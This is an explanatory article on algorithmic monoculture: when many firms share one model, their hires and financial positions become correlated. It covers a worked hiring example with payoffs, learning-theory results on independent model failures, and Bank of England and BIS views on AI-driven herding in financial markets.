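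A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own assessor ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the assessors and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

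| | Other firm uses its own assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own assessor | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gets better hires with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 123.6, less than the 124.1 they would have averaged if both had kept their own assessors.

This happens for two reasons. When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. With its own assessor, it would evaluate the candidates afresh and could find the best one if the other firm had missed them. Also, some of a firm's gain comes at its rival's expense, because a firm with a better list is more likely to take the best candidate before the rival can choose.

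Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in the Mallows model, however good the assessors are, there is some level of accuracy for the algorithm that produces this result. The range of such levels can be narrow. In the example, the harm arises only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms might not both adopt the algorithm, and above it they do better by sharing it.

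The harm is also usually small in the worked cases. It is about 0.5% here and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which has a different pattern of mistakes. Sharing does no harm under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking.

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, when firms choose for themselves, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would achieve. They regard this as reassuring, although a loss of up to half is still large.

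The guarantee holds only if no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how biased sources can be, so that they often rank some pairs in the wrong order, the loss can also be unlimited. This is a serious limitation for AI models, since a shared bias against some applicants is one of the main worries about using the same model everywhere. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of hires, not rare disasters such as five systems failing at once.

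### What learning theory allows

A developer might train several models on the same data, hoping that each will be accurate but that they will seldom all fail the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this is possible for models that give yes-or-no answers. The answer depends on whether the mistakes come from the data or from random choices made during training.

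Missing data is the harder problem. Suppose that well-qualified people with an unusual background make up 1% of applicants. A sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, ten models trained on it may all reject such people, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from applicants who should be rejected. Training another ten models on the same sample would not help. A sample of about 690 applicants would reduce the chance of missing the group to one in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that in cases like this no training method can avoid the need for more data.

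If the mistakes come from random choices during training, training more models with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of every model failing a particular person can then fall exponentially with the number of models. The proof requires a learning method that is usually right about that person and, for any given set of random choices, gives the same answer about that person on most samples of data. Such methods exist for a wide range of problems but need a great deal of data.

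Giving each model its own share of the data is usually more practical, because the models then make independent mistakes about any one person. But if the amount of data is fixed, each model has less to learn from and will probably be less accurate. Even so, an earlier result cited by Cohen and colleagues implies that when a perfect rule exists, two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails.

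Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams". A bank comparing suppliers therefore has reason to ask where each supplier's training data came from. Their theory does not cover models that share a pre-trained base, a case they leave to future work.

### What financial authorities ask for

Losses in financial markets often compound. If many firms sell the same asset at once, its price falls, which can force firms that invested borrowed money to sell as well. Each firm decides for itself, and none pays the full cost of worsening the others' losses.

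The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that widespread use of a few models or data sets could lead traders to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress. It also warned that a flaw in widely used components could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks, and compared this to the collective mispricing before the 2008 financial crisis. But it noted that AI could make markets more resilient by improving firms' risk management, or make investments less alike by tailoring them to individual clients.

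The Bank did not ask firms to use different models. It pointed to existing rules on testing and governing models, on senior managers' accountability and on keeping important services running during disruption. It also said that some providers of AI models could eventually come under a separate regime for outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators published rules for that regime in November 2024. Otherwise the Bank planned mainly to monitor the risk through market data and surveys of firms, and said that greater reliance on common models might later need different oversight.

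In its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (June 2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, made recommendations for supervisors rather than firms. It said supervisors should see more of how market participants use AI, so that they can detect "model-driven correlated exposures" and herding. It also said cyber resilience requirements should reflect the financial system's reliance on a few technology providers.

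This emphasis on supervisors makes sense because a single firm cannot tell how many others hold similar positions for similar reasons. It also means firms have been under little direct pressure to diversify.

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It said it was simulating the risks, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank said that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through "common technologies and providers".

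The Bank's November assessment also considered AI agents that respond to similar information. Even if every agent works as intended, they could move deposits and investments so quickly that firms and regulators have less time to react, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. In a survey it published with the Financial Conduct Authority in October, 46% of financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.
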